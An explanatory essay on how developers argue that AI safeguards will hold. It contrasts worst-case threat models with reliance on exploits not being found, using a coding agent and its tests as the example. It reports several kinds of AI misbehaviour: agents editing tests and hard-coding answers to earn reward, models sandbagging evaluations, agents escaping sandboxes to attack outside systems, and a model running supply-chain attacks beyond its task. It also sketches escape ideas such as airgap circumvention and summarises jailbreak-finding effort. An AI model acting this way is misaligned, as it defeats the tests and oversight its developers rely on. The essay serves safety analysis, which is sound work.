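# Designing AI safeguards against worst-case adversaries versus counting on exploits not being found

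## Two ways to argue that a safeguard will hold

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a harmful outcome from an AI system. It may be a program that checks the system's work, a filter on what the system reads or writes, a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), a human reviewer, or a penalty during training. Developers argue in two ways that a safeguard will hold. Some assume an opponent who tries everything within stated limits, and show that the safeguard holds anyway. Others make a search-failure assumption, which means they count on a search missing a way around the safeguard, although one may well exist. That can be a reasonable bet with a weak system, but people often make it without noticing, and it can become a bad one when a more capable system replaces the old one, even if the safeguard stays the same.

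### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, has to write a function that counts the days between two dates. It earns a reward if the function passes twenty tests, each of which compares the function's answer for a pair of dates with the correct one. The tests and the program that runs them are the safeguard, since they are supposed to stop bad code from earning the reward.

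An optimizer is any process that searches among options for one that scores well by some measure. This small setting contains two, and neither has to be hostile. One is the agent, which drafts a function, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. The other is the training process, which adjusts the agent so that whatever earned reward becomes more likely next time.

An exploit is an input, plan or output that gets past a safeguard, or earns a reward, without doing what the designers intended. For example, suppose an agent has to write a function that takes two dates and passes twenty tests. The agent could write a lookup table that holds the twenty expected answers and returns zero for every other pair of dates. It could also edit the test file so that every comparison succeeds, or end the test run early in a way that the test program records as a pass.

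*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists cases in which agents changed tests or expected outputs, or wrote code that branches on the names and sample inputs in the visible tests. In one case, an agent fixing a bug in Django, a widely used web framework, acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests but still created a new file in the project's test directory so that it could run the file. The agent seems to have done this to check its own work, and it is hard to see malice in that.

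Search strength is how likely an optimizer is to find an option that exists, given its skill, computing power, time and information. Information is easy to overlook. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained four open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. They supplied facts about the testing environment either by describing the mechanism in the prompt or by training the model beforehand on synthetic documents. The reward came mainly from a leaky evaluator, and the researchers audited the results with a strict evaluator that did not affect the reward. The gap between the two pass rates gives only a rough idea of how much apparent success consists of exploits, because the strict evaluator is also a safeguard and may itself be exploitable.

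### Four claims that sound alike

If the developers of the date-counting agent say that their tests are safe to use as a reward, they could mean any of four things.

They could mean that no exploit exists, so the agent can get the reward only by writing a correct function. For the date function this is false, because the lookup table passes, and twenty tests don't show what a function does with millions of other pairs of dates. For a smaller task it could be true. If the function takes a single byte as input, developers can test all 256 possible inputs, and a lookup table that passes every test is a correct program. The agent must also be unable to edit the tests or cut the run short, so the claim has to cover everything the agent can do, not only the content of the tests. The claim is about the safeguard alone, so if it is true, the strength of the optimizer makes no difference.

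Or they could mean that an exploit exists but takes too much work to find. Suppose the test program stores a secret 128-bit key and accepts any result that has the key attached. The agent could get a false result accepted by guessing the key, but there are 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and no coding agent will get through a noticeable fraction of them. This claim depends on both the safeguard (how much work the easiest exploit takes) and the optimizer (how much work it can do), and it may be wrong about either. If someone has left the key in a file that the agent can open, the agent only has to read that file. Developers who call an exploit "hard to find" often have no estimate of either amount of work, and mean only that they themselves would find it hard.

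Another argument is that the tests may be full of holes, but the agent puts its effort into counting days and doesn't look for them. This argument depends on the optimizer rather than the safeguard, so it has to be made separately for each optimizer in the system. An agent that ignores the tests may still accidentally write a function that passes for the wrong reason, and the training process, which is also an optimizer, will then reinforce whatever produced that function.

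Finally, the developers may mean that nobody has found an exploit so far. For example, they may have watched ten thousand runs in which every passing function looked honest. That result depends on how strong the optimizers in those runs were and on whether the people watching could recognise an exploit. It may be evidence for any of the other claims, but people can easily mistake it for one of them, even though it describes only past searches and not the safeguard itself or the next agent.

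Someone who argues from a worst-case opponent has to show that no exploit exists, or that every exploit takes more resources than the opponent has. Someone who argues from a clean record is making a search-failure assumption, which is that people or systems looking for an exploit will not find one. A claim that exploits take too many resources belongs to the first kind of argument if someone has worked out how much they take, and to the second if no one has. An argument that the agent won't look for exploits is harder to classify. It assumes there will be no search, rather than that a search will fail, but it still depends on the exploit staying undiscovered, unless the agent would decline to use one it found by accident.

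### The objection to an empty search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, gave an early statement of this contrast in AI safety on Arbital, a wiki of explanatory articles. His page *Non-adversarial principle* considers an AI whose developers do not want it on the internet. They might airgap it, which means removing every network connection from its hardware. Yudkowsky argues that they are then trying to ensure that a search for a route to the internet fails, a plan he summarizes as "the AI searches, but doesn't find anything".

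Yudkowsky distrusts this plan because the search may cover some class of strategies that the developers never imagined. An AI might produce mobile-phone signals by modulating its own memory accesses, or talk its operators into letting it out. He adds that neither of these would be unexpected, because people have already thought of anything they can write down. This makes the objection hard to answer with a longer list of precautions. Developers who block the exploits named above, such as lookup tables, edits to the test file and early exits, learn little about exploits that nobody has thought of. Even if they had ruled out every exploit, Yudkowsky argues, they would find it hard to become confident that they had.

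In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky goes further. He argues that developers should imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do something disastrous, they should treat that as a bug now. He compares such an AI to a rocket whose software would blow up the engines when four planets line up. NASA's engineers would consider this a serious bug even if no such alignment was due for a century. Likewise, an advanced agent's safety should never depend on a guess about what it cannot work out. On this view, if an AI searches for a way past a safeguard, the design is already faulty, even if everyone is confident that the search will fail.

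Yudkowsky would still install an airgap, much as engineers build a concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor without planning for the core to melt. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* accordingly treats relying on the AI's search to find no exploit as a fallback behind designs in which the AI's aims are good enough to make any search harmless, or in which the AI does not search in the dangerous domain at all.

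Whether anyone can build such designs is a major open problem, according to Arbital. Many searches that people want an agent to run include searches that they do not want. A sufficiently capable agent looking for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. The wanted and unwanted searches are even harder to separate in the coding agent. If its goal is a program that passes the tests, its search for good programs is already a search for exploits, because both pass the tests.

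The objection rests on thought experiments, and its strength depends on how much more the optimizer can find than the developers can think of. With a small model and a date function, the developers may well be able to think of nearly everything the model could try. They lose that advantage as the model improves, and they may not be able to tell when this has happened.

### When the rarity of exploits is reassuring

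Very few of the programs that an agent might write would exploit the tests by rewriting the test file. How reassuring this is depends on how the program is selected. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguished two situations that he thought AI safety researchers often confused.

In one situation, something is optimizing against you. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the proposed actions of an AI whose aims conflict with theirs. The AI will probably come up with a harmful action that all ten miss, even though only a tiny fraction of possible actions are devastating, because it is searching for those. In the other situation, a process selects among options without aiming for harm, and the danger is that most of the options are bad. His example is stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which adjusts a network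 in small steps to improve its score. Some researchers argue that most of the networks this procedure could reach have bad aims. If they are right, training will probably produce one of those. But if half the reachable networks were fine, the odds would be even, because the procedure is not trying to find a bad one. The argument in this situation is therefore about how common bad networks are, and evidence that they are rare would be reassuring.

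Somebody who finds a danger far-fetched needs a different answer in each situation. Where there is adversarial selection, Shlegeris writes, the sceptic has to claim that there is no such selection, that bad actions do not exist, or that they are too hard for an adversary to find. These correspond closely to three of the claims about the coding agent, namely that it is not looking for an exploit, that no exploit exists, or that the exploit would take too much effort. Shlegeris does not list the claim that nobody has found an exploit so far.

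Selection can make a rare outcome likely without changing the underlying distribution. Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), which argues that AI safety needs mathematical precision, illustrates this with numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003 percent of the time; Garrabrant's figure of 0.006 percent matches the chance of landing beyond 4 in either direction. If *p* is the chance for one draw, the chance that the largest of *n* independent draws exceeds 4 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is about 3 percent for a thousand draws, 27 percent for ten thousand and 96 percent for a hundred thousand. With a million draws, it is practically certain.

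Nobody in that example wants numbers above 4 out of malice, and Garrabrant says explicitly that any optimization, hostile or not, has this effect on small probabilities. A reply to Shlegeris's post made the same point using software engineering. Engineers plan for the worst case even though most users don't want to break anything, because users are still trying to get something and optimization tends to end up in corner cases.

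In linear programming, which maximizes a quantity such as profit subject to limits that plot as straight lines, a best plan lies at a literal corner. With two products to make, the allowed plans form a polygon, and plans of equal profit lie along parallel lines. As the lecture notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* explain, a line moved in the direction of higher profit last touches the polygon either at a single corner or along a whole edge, which has corners too. Several limits bind at once at a corner. If someone has drawn one of those limits slightly wrong, a plan from the middle of the polygon will probably be unaffected, but the best plan may depend on that error.

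Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016) gives a more vivid example of the same tendency. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had once suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful optimizer would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, because smaller smiles allow more of them. The goal rewards the number of smiles but doesn't constrain their size, and, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell has observed, maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. Similarly, twenty tests constrain a date function at twenty points and leave it unconstrained everywhere else. Yudkowsky argues that forbidding one extreme solution does not fix the problem, since the best remaining option is likely to be extreme in some other way.

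This complicates Shlegeris's remark that gradient descent is not working against anyone. He was discussing networks with bad aims that get through training, and a network's hidden aims may have no effect on its score. An exploit in the coding agent's tests does affect the score, so training selects for it. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 at some task is an exploit. If one attempt in ten is an honest solution, only about one passing program in 10,000 is an exploit, and the rarity of exploits is reassuring. If the task is so hard that only one attempt in ten million succeeds honestly, about 99 percent of the passing programs are exploits. Exploits are equally rare among attempts in both cases, and nobody intends any harm in either. An assessment of an optimizer should therefore establish whether exploits score well on the measure it selects by, and its attitude to its overseers may not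 matter.

Any one of the four claims could be true today of some coding agent and its tests. It is harder to tell which claims would still be true if the agent improved and the tests stayed the same. A threat model, which is a written statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can do, helps answer that question. Readers also need a way to tell which of the claims a given safety argument is using.

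## Assuming an opponent who tries everything within a fixed budget

To check a claim that a safeguard will hold, we need to know which opponent it has to hold against. A threat model describes that opponent's goal, knowledge and resources. For the date-counting agent, the goal might be to earn the reward with a wrong function. The agent might know the full source code of the test program. Its resources might be a thousand submissions and the ability to write files in its own folder, but not to change the test program.

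A bounded adversary uses resources like these as harmfully as possible, up to the stated limit. The developers assume that their agent behaves this way, without having to believe it, because a safeguard that survives the worst use of a thousand submissions also survives a lazy or accidental one. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages have no eavesdropper.

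A claim that a safeguard works holds only under the assumptions of its threat model, including the attacker's goal and number of attempts. Tests that reject incorrect functions may do nothing to stop an agent from copying private data off the machine, and a safeguard that survives a thousand submissions may fail after a million.

### Letting the opponent know the design

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. An army that relies on a secret design has to replace the whole system after a leak, instead of just choosing a new key.

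The developers of the date-counting agent can apply the same principle. If they use the same twenty pairs of dates every time, an agent that learns them once can exploit them in every later test. If the test program instead draws twenty new pairs at random after the agent hands in each function, a function that is wrong for at least half of all pairs passes with a probability of at most (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Reading the test program or working on the function for a year doesn't help the agent, because no function that is wrong that often can do better. Over a thousand submissions, the chance that any such function passes is at most 1,000 × (1/2)^20, or about one in a thousand.

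Cryptographers call this form of claim concrete security. It means that no attacker running for time *t* succeeds with probability above *ε*. In the example, *t* is a thousand submissions and *ε* is one in a thousand. "No attacker" covers every strategy, including those the developers never thought of.

The claim holds only if the agent cannot predict the draw or tamper with the test program, and it covers only functions that are wrong at least half the time. A function that fails for one pair in a hundred passes all twenty tests about 82 percent of the time, so developers who care about such errors need more tests. In most of cryptography nobody can count the possibilities like this, so designers rely on hardness assumptions, which are precise claims that no feasible algorithm solves a certain problem.

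### Safes rated in minutes

Makers of burglary-resistant safes also state a budget, but they support the claim with a test instead of a calculation. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) sorts safes into classes in its standard UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). For class TL-15, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers attack the safe with tools such as hammers of up to eight pounds, pry bars of up to five feet, lock picks and electric drills. The safe passes if, after fifteen minutes, they have neither opened the door nor made a six-square-inch hole.

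The fifteen minutes are net working time, so the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe. Class TL-30 allows thirty minutes and adds power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. They also get about twenty minutes to plan the attack, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, which notes that an ordinary burglar would have no such information about the safe.

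A rating means that a safe resisted the testers for a set number of minutes, and the same testers might well get in if they had longer. This makes the rating useful to a jeweller whose alarm brings guards within ten minutes, but much less useful to the owner of an empty holiday home. The rating also applies only to the kind of attack tested. The TL-15 and TL-30 tests cover the door and front face, and a bulletin from UL (2009) lists separate classes for attacks on the whole body and for attacks with torches or explosives. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems*, which covers break-ins to buildings, similarly defines a threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack.

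### AI safeguards rated in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures the strength of AI safeguards in a similar unit. Its red team plays the attacker and looks for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and over seven hours on the later one, about forty times as long. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

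In 2026, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for getting help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For the later GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety documentation.

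These times are weaker evidence of security than a safe's rating. A fifteen-minute rating means that the safe was still closed after fifteen minutes. AISI's seven hours is how long one team took to find an exploit that defeated the safeguard, and another team might find it in one hour.

They also measure how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, which can be much more than it takes to use one. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it. AISI's ten-minute result came from a publicly known vulnerability, so someone else had already done most of the searching.

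The time needed for a jailbreak depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content (*State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk for the research nonprofit FAR.AI). A single figure for the model's safeguards would hide this difference.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit that recombines known techniques. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost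 more than $14,000.

GPT-5.6 therefore looks strong against FAR.AI's toolkit and fairly weak against AISI's experts. Before releasing the model, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported, so the two teams didn't face quite the same safeguards. But AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods, and FAR.AI warns that its headline costs assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

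Developers also publish refusal rates, which measure average performance on a set of test requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is real progress on those tests, but an attacker can choose requests that are more likely to succeed than the average one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a check is right 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1 percent. A refusal rate shows how well a model resists an attacker with a fixed budget only if the developer also states how many requests the attacker can send and how well it can choose them.

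### When a stand-in plays the adversary

Safe testers and red teams are people or models that stand in for the real adversary in a test. The result carries over to the real adversary only if the stand-in is at least as capable, has the same access, really tries, and covers the same situations. Safe testers meet these conditions fairly well, since they are experts with blueprints who attack the same kind of safe that a burglar would. AI control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if a model were working against its developers, depend on the same four conditions. It is much harder to show that these conditions hold when the real adversary is a future model that is stronger than every stand-in available today.

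For such a model, the premise about capability is false by definition. The testers can only hope that the gap is too small to matter, but a recent AISI test shows how much it can matter. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network had been through a security design review and contained no intentionally planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take it over. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all twelve.

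Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this. A tester who had used Sol as the stand-in for an opponent would have seen every attack fail, and those failures would have been almost no evidence about what the next generation could do. The network was easier than AISI intended because a configuration error gave the Astra models extra access to internal systems at the start. The result therefore applies to an intruder who is already inside, and doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside.

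Testers can try to make up for a weaker stand-in by giving it more time, better tools or inside information. Better tools can help a great deal. After AISI improved the software around one model, the model needed only about 13 percent of its earlier text-processing budget to reach a 25 percent success rate on a set of cyber tasks. But nobody knows how much extra help makes up for a given lack of skill. If a stand-in would never think of a certain kind of attack, doubling its budget may only produce twice as many of the same kinds of failures.

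Equal access looks easier to arrange because the testers decide what access to grant, but they may be wrong about what the real model can reach. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the open internet. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts both incidents. The OpenAI agents gained access they did not have at the start, so a stronger model may start with the same permissions as the stand-in and end up with more. The premise about access therefore partly depends on the one about capability.

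Lack of effort is less of a worry with human testers than with models. "We try really hard to get the answers out," Davies says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A model may sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* had no evidence of models doing it spontaneously. Detection methods also became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

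The evidence since then is suggestive at best. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was in an evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that this led it to underperform on biology tests. But the results were mixed, and a model that was no better at biology could have produced the same scores. Still, the case illustrates the awkward choice testers face between the strongest model, whose effort they may be unable to verify, and an older one that they have more reason to trust but that is further from the real opponent in skill.

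The last premise is that the test covers the situations in which the safeguard will operate. Help Net Security describes an AISI test of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use, although the targets were outside the scope of its task. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have acted differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. Nobody knows whether the rate would be higher or lower in a real setting.

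A stronger model would probably be better at noticing such signs, so this premise weakens as models improve. Such a model might also create situations that no tester anticipated. AISI concluded that a full assessment requires finding new kinds of failure that earlier models never showed, and called this an open technical question.

### When the stand-in was too weak

Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. During the 2010s, many researchers published defences against such changes. They usually tested these defences themselves with standard attacks, and some defences passed tests that were too easy.

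Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). All nine came from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Standard attacks decide which pixels to change by using the gradient, a calculation of how each pixel affects the classifier's answer. Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or a step like rounding. This stalled the standard attacks, mainly by making the pictures that fooled the classifier harder to find rather than by eliminating them. When Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

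One of the defences that did not rely on this effect was adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked pictures. Attackers who knew the design tailored their methods to it and could change each pixel by about 3 percent of its range. The classifier still labelled a modest 47 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly.

Later researchers therefore tried to use adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen of these newer defences and broke them all. This shows that an attack meant to be adaptive can still be too weak, but it doesn't estimate how many published defences would fail, because they chose the thirteen as instructive examples. The defences had usually been tested by their inventors, who could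 stop when their own attack failed, whereas Tramèr and colleagues kept looking for one that worked.

In 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported much the same pattern for language-model safeguards in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In all three cases, the real opponents had roughly the same skills as the original testers. The original tests failed because the testers put in too little effort or chose the wrong attacks, not because they were less capable. Testers facing a future model could make the same mistakes and also be less capable than their opponent.

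### When the worst case is too much to ask

If stand-ins are so unreliable, developers might want a guarantee against every possible opponent. According to one reply to Shlegeris's post on worst-case thinking, such guarantees are usually impossible in machine learning because of the no free lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that all learning methods do equally well on average on unseen data if every pattern in that data is equally likely. A worst-case opponent makes a guarantee even harder, because if it can choose the right answers after a classifier has given its own, it can make every answer wrong, however well the classifier is trained. Another reply expressed doubt that anyone could make language models fully robust to attack with the techniques of the time, and predicted that even a fairly restricted adversary would be too much for a model that also had to stay accurate.

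The objection is right about unlimited opponents, but the person who raised it also thought it perfectly reasonable to treat one particular part of the environment as worst-case. A further reply gave an example. A learner can't guarantee accurate predictions against an opponent who controls the outcomes, but it can guarantee low regret, meaning it does almost as well as the best of several options would have done in hindsight.

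Suppose a learner follows one of ten forecasters each day for 10,000 days, and an opponent picks the outcomes. The opponent may know the learner's method but not its random choice for that day. With *N* forecasters and *T* days, known methods limit the learner's expected number of mistakes to at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2) more than the best forecaster makes. Here that is about 107 extra mistakes, or one day in a hundred. If the best forecaster is wrong half the time, the learner will be too, but the guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes.

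For AI agents, it is often more useful to guarantee what the agent can do than what the model will decide. Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences built on a language model's own judgment may be impossible, because its behaviour is probabilistic and nobody can verify that it will always follow a policy. They contrast this with ordinary computer security, where fixed mechanisms enforce limits the same way every time.

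They give the example of an agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, that a task is finished. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If a mechanism outside the model enforces this limit, an attacker who completely controls the model still can't delete a project. This claim covers the model's worst possible behavior, so testing it doesn't require a stand-in for the model.

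The claim is also narrow. The attacker could still post something harmful in the comment box, and the mechanism could have a flaw. The rules also have to change whenever the user asks for something new, and writing them correctly from a short, vague request is an unsolved problem. Similarly, a guarantee that an image classifier withstands tiny changes to pixels does not cover a sticker on a road sign. A narrower bound makes a guarantee easier to obtain, but the developers then have to show that the real opponent stays within it.

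## What a failed search for exploits shows, and what a proof adds

If testers attack a safeguard and every attack fails, they learn only that those particular attacks fail. A single successful attack would show that an exploit exists, and anyone who doubted it could run the attack again.

### One example against every input

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this asymmetry with two terms from mathematical logic. Both terms involve properties that a program can always finish checking, such as whether anything escapes a sandbox when it runs on one input for a million steps. A Σ1 ("sigma-one") statement has the form "at least one case has this property", and a Π1 ("pi-one") statement has the form "every case has this property". "This sandbox has an exploit" is Σ1, and a single input that causes an escape proves it. "This sandbox has no exploit" is Π1 because it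 covers every input and every number of steps. No list of harmless runs can prove it unless someone knows that the list is complete.

The attacker therefore has the easier job. Like the attacker, a mathematician trying to prove a theorem needs to succeed only once. If the search for a proof fails, the mathematician has lost only time, because nobody takes the failure as evidence that no proof exists. But when a search for exploits fails, defenders often conclude that the safeguard has none and rely on the safeguard.

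A better searcher does not solve the problem. In many current AI systems, a model proposes candidates and a separate program checks each one. Kang and Kim prove that for any proposer a computer could run, and any computable rule for when to stop, such a system will return "none found" for infinitely many programs that do have an exploit.

Under mild conditions on what counts as a violation, any procedure for detecting exploits must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could correct its answers by listing those programs in a lookup table. The corrected procedure would then determine, for every program, whether it has an exploit. Such a detector could also be used to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. A model trained on every known exploit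 will find more exploits within a given budget, but "none found" still won't be trustworthy in general.

This theorem is about procedures that must work for all programs. It gives no estimate of how often a procedure is wrong about programs people actually write, and the infinitely many mistakes could all concern programs nobody would want. It rules out a general guarantee, but a failed search may still be good evidence about a particular sandbox.

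One reply is that Turing's theorem concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory, while real computers are finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. Kang and Kim accept this, but point out that nobody can carry out the check. The one-byte function needed only 256 tests, but a computer with one gigabyte of memory has eight billion bits, and the number of its possible states has about 2.4 billion digits. Testers of a real system will never cover more than a minute part of its states, so in practice their list is always incomplete.

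Developers can also put the program in a sandbox, which is meant to block forbidden actions whatever the program tries to do, but Kang and Kim argue that it blocks only actions that pass through it. If developers can list every route out, they can check each one. Otherwise, they have replaced a claim about every input to the program with one about every route past the sandbox. This can still be worthwhile, because a sandbox is usually much simpler than the program inside it.

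In July 2026, agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI's report describes as tested and validated, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to Kang and Kim. The tests had not covered the weaknesses the agents found.

### What ten thousand clean tests show

Clean tests can still support a claim about how often a safeguard fails. Suppose each use fails independently with probability *p*, and the tests are a random sample of such uses. The chance that *n* tests all pass is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

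After *n* tests with no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were higher, all *n* tests would come back clean less than one time in twenty.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 uses. A failure rate at that bound would produce about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't establish that. As in Garrabrant's example of draws from a bell curve, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the failure rate. The following table shows how much this chance can differ before and after release.

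| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests are all clean | Chance of at least one failure in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | more than 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 1% |

If the true rate is one in 100,000, the developers will probably see a perfect record in testing and then about ten failures in a million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Ten wrong date calculations may be a nuisance, while ten leaks of private data could be a scandal. The developers would need about 58 million clean tests to be 95 percent confident that the chance of any failure in a million uses is below 5 percent.

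The rule also assumes the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, a clean record bounds the rate of noticeable failures, and the bound on the true rate doubles to six in 10,000. The problem is worse if the model hides bad behaviour from the testers, because the share they miss may then be unknown.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean test result doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same query a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, called the elicitation probability.

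The most dangerous queries dominate the risk, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows, with its logarithm shrinking by roughly the same factor for each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6 and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10^5. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Applying that factor again gives about 1 in 15,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and once more gives about 1 in 3,000 for the worst of 100,000. The real method fits the trend to the ten highest values in the test set, so a few unusual queries can skew the forecast.

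To test their forecasting method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get instructions for making them. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the risk in larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make developers overconfident. When forecasting the single worst query, their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

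They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query has its own probability *p_i* of producing one. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p_1*)(1 − *p_2*)…(1 − *p_n*), which reduces to the earlier 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* when all the probabilities are equal. This risk can be high over many queries even if no single query is likely to succeed.

The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue in larger deployments, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt their queries to the model's answers. If real users ask new kinds of questions, or real attackers learn from refusals, the trend may not hold.

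Other researchers have tried to measure rare failures by making them more common during the test and then correcting for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that creates unsafe versions of a model, samples harmful answers from those, and uses the difference between the versions to estimate how likely the original model is to give such an answer. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given query from 500 samples. Five hundred ordinary samples would contain an answer that rare only about 5 percent of the time.

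*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It studies prompts that make a model waste computing power on extremely long or repetitive answers. Suppose each round keeps the tenth of prompts with the longest answers and generates similar prompts for the next round. Six rounds reach prompts that make up about one in a million of the original distribution, although no round has to find anything rarer than one in ten. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate a probability.

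Red teaming usually can't produce such a number, as Eshra and colleagues point out. It finds severe failures by moving towards prompts that cause them, but doesn't measure how common those prompts are. Their own method does, but only for an artificial distribution of prompts built from another language model's vocabulary. They warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour will happen in real use, and the probabilities changed substantially when they built the prompts from a different model.

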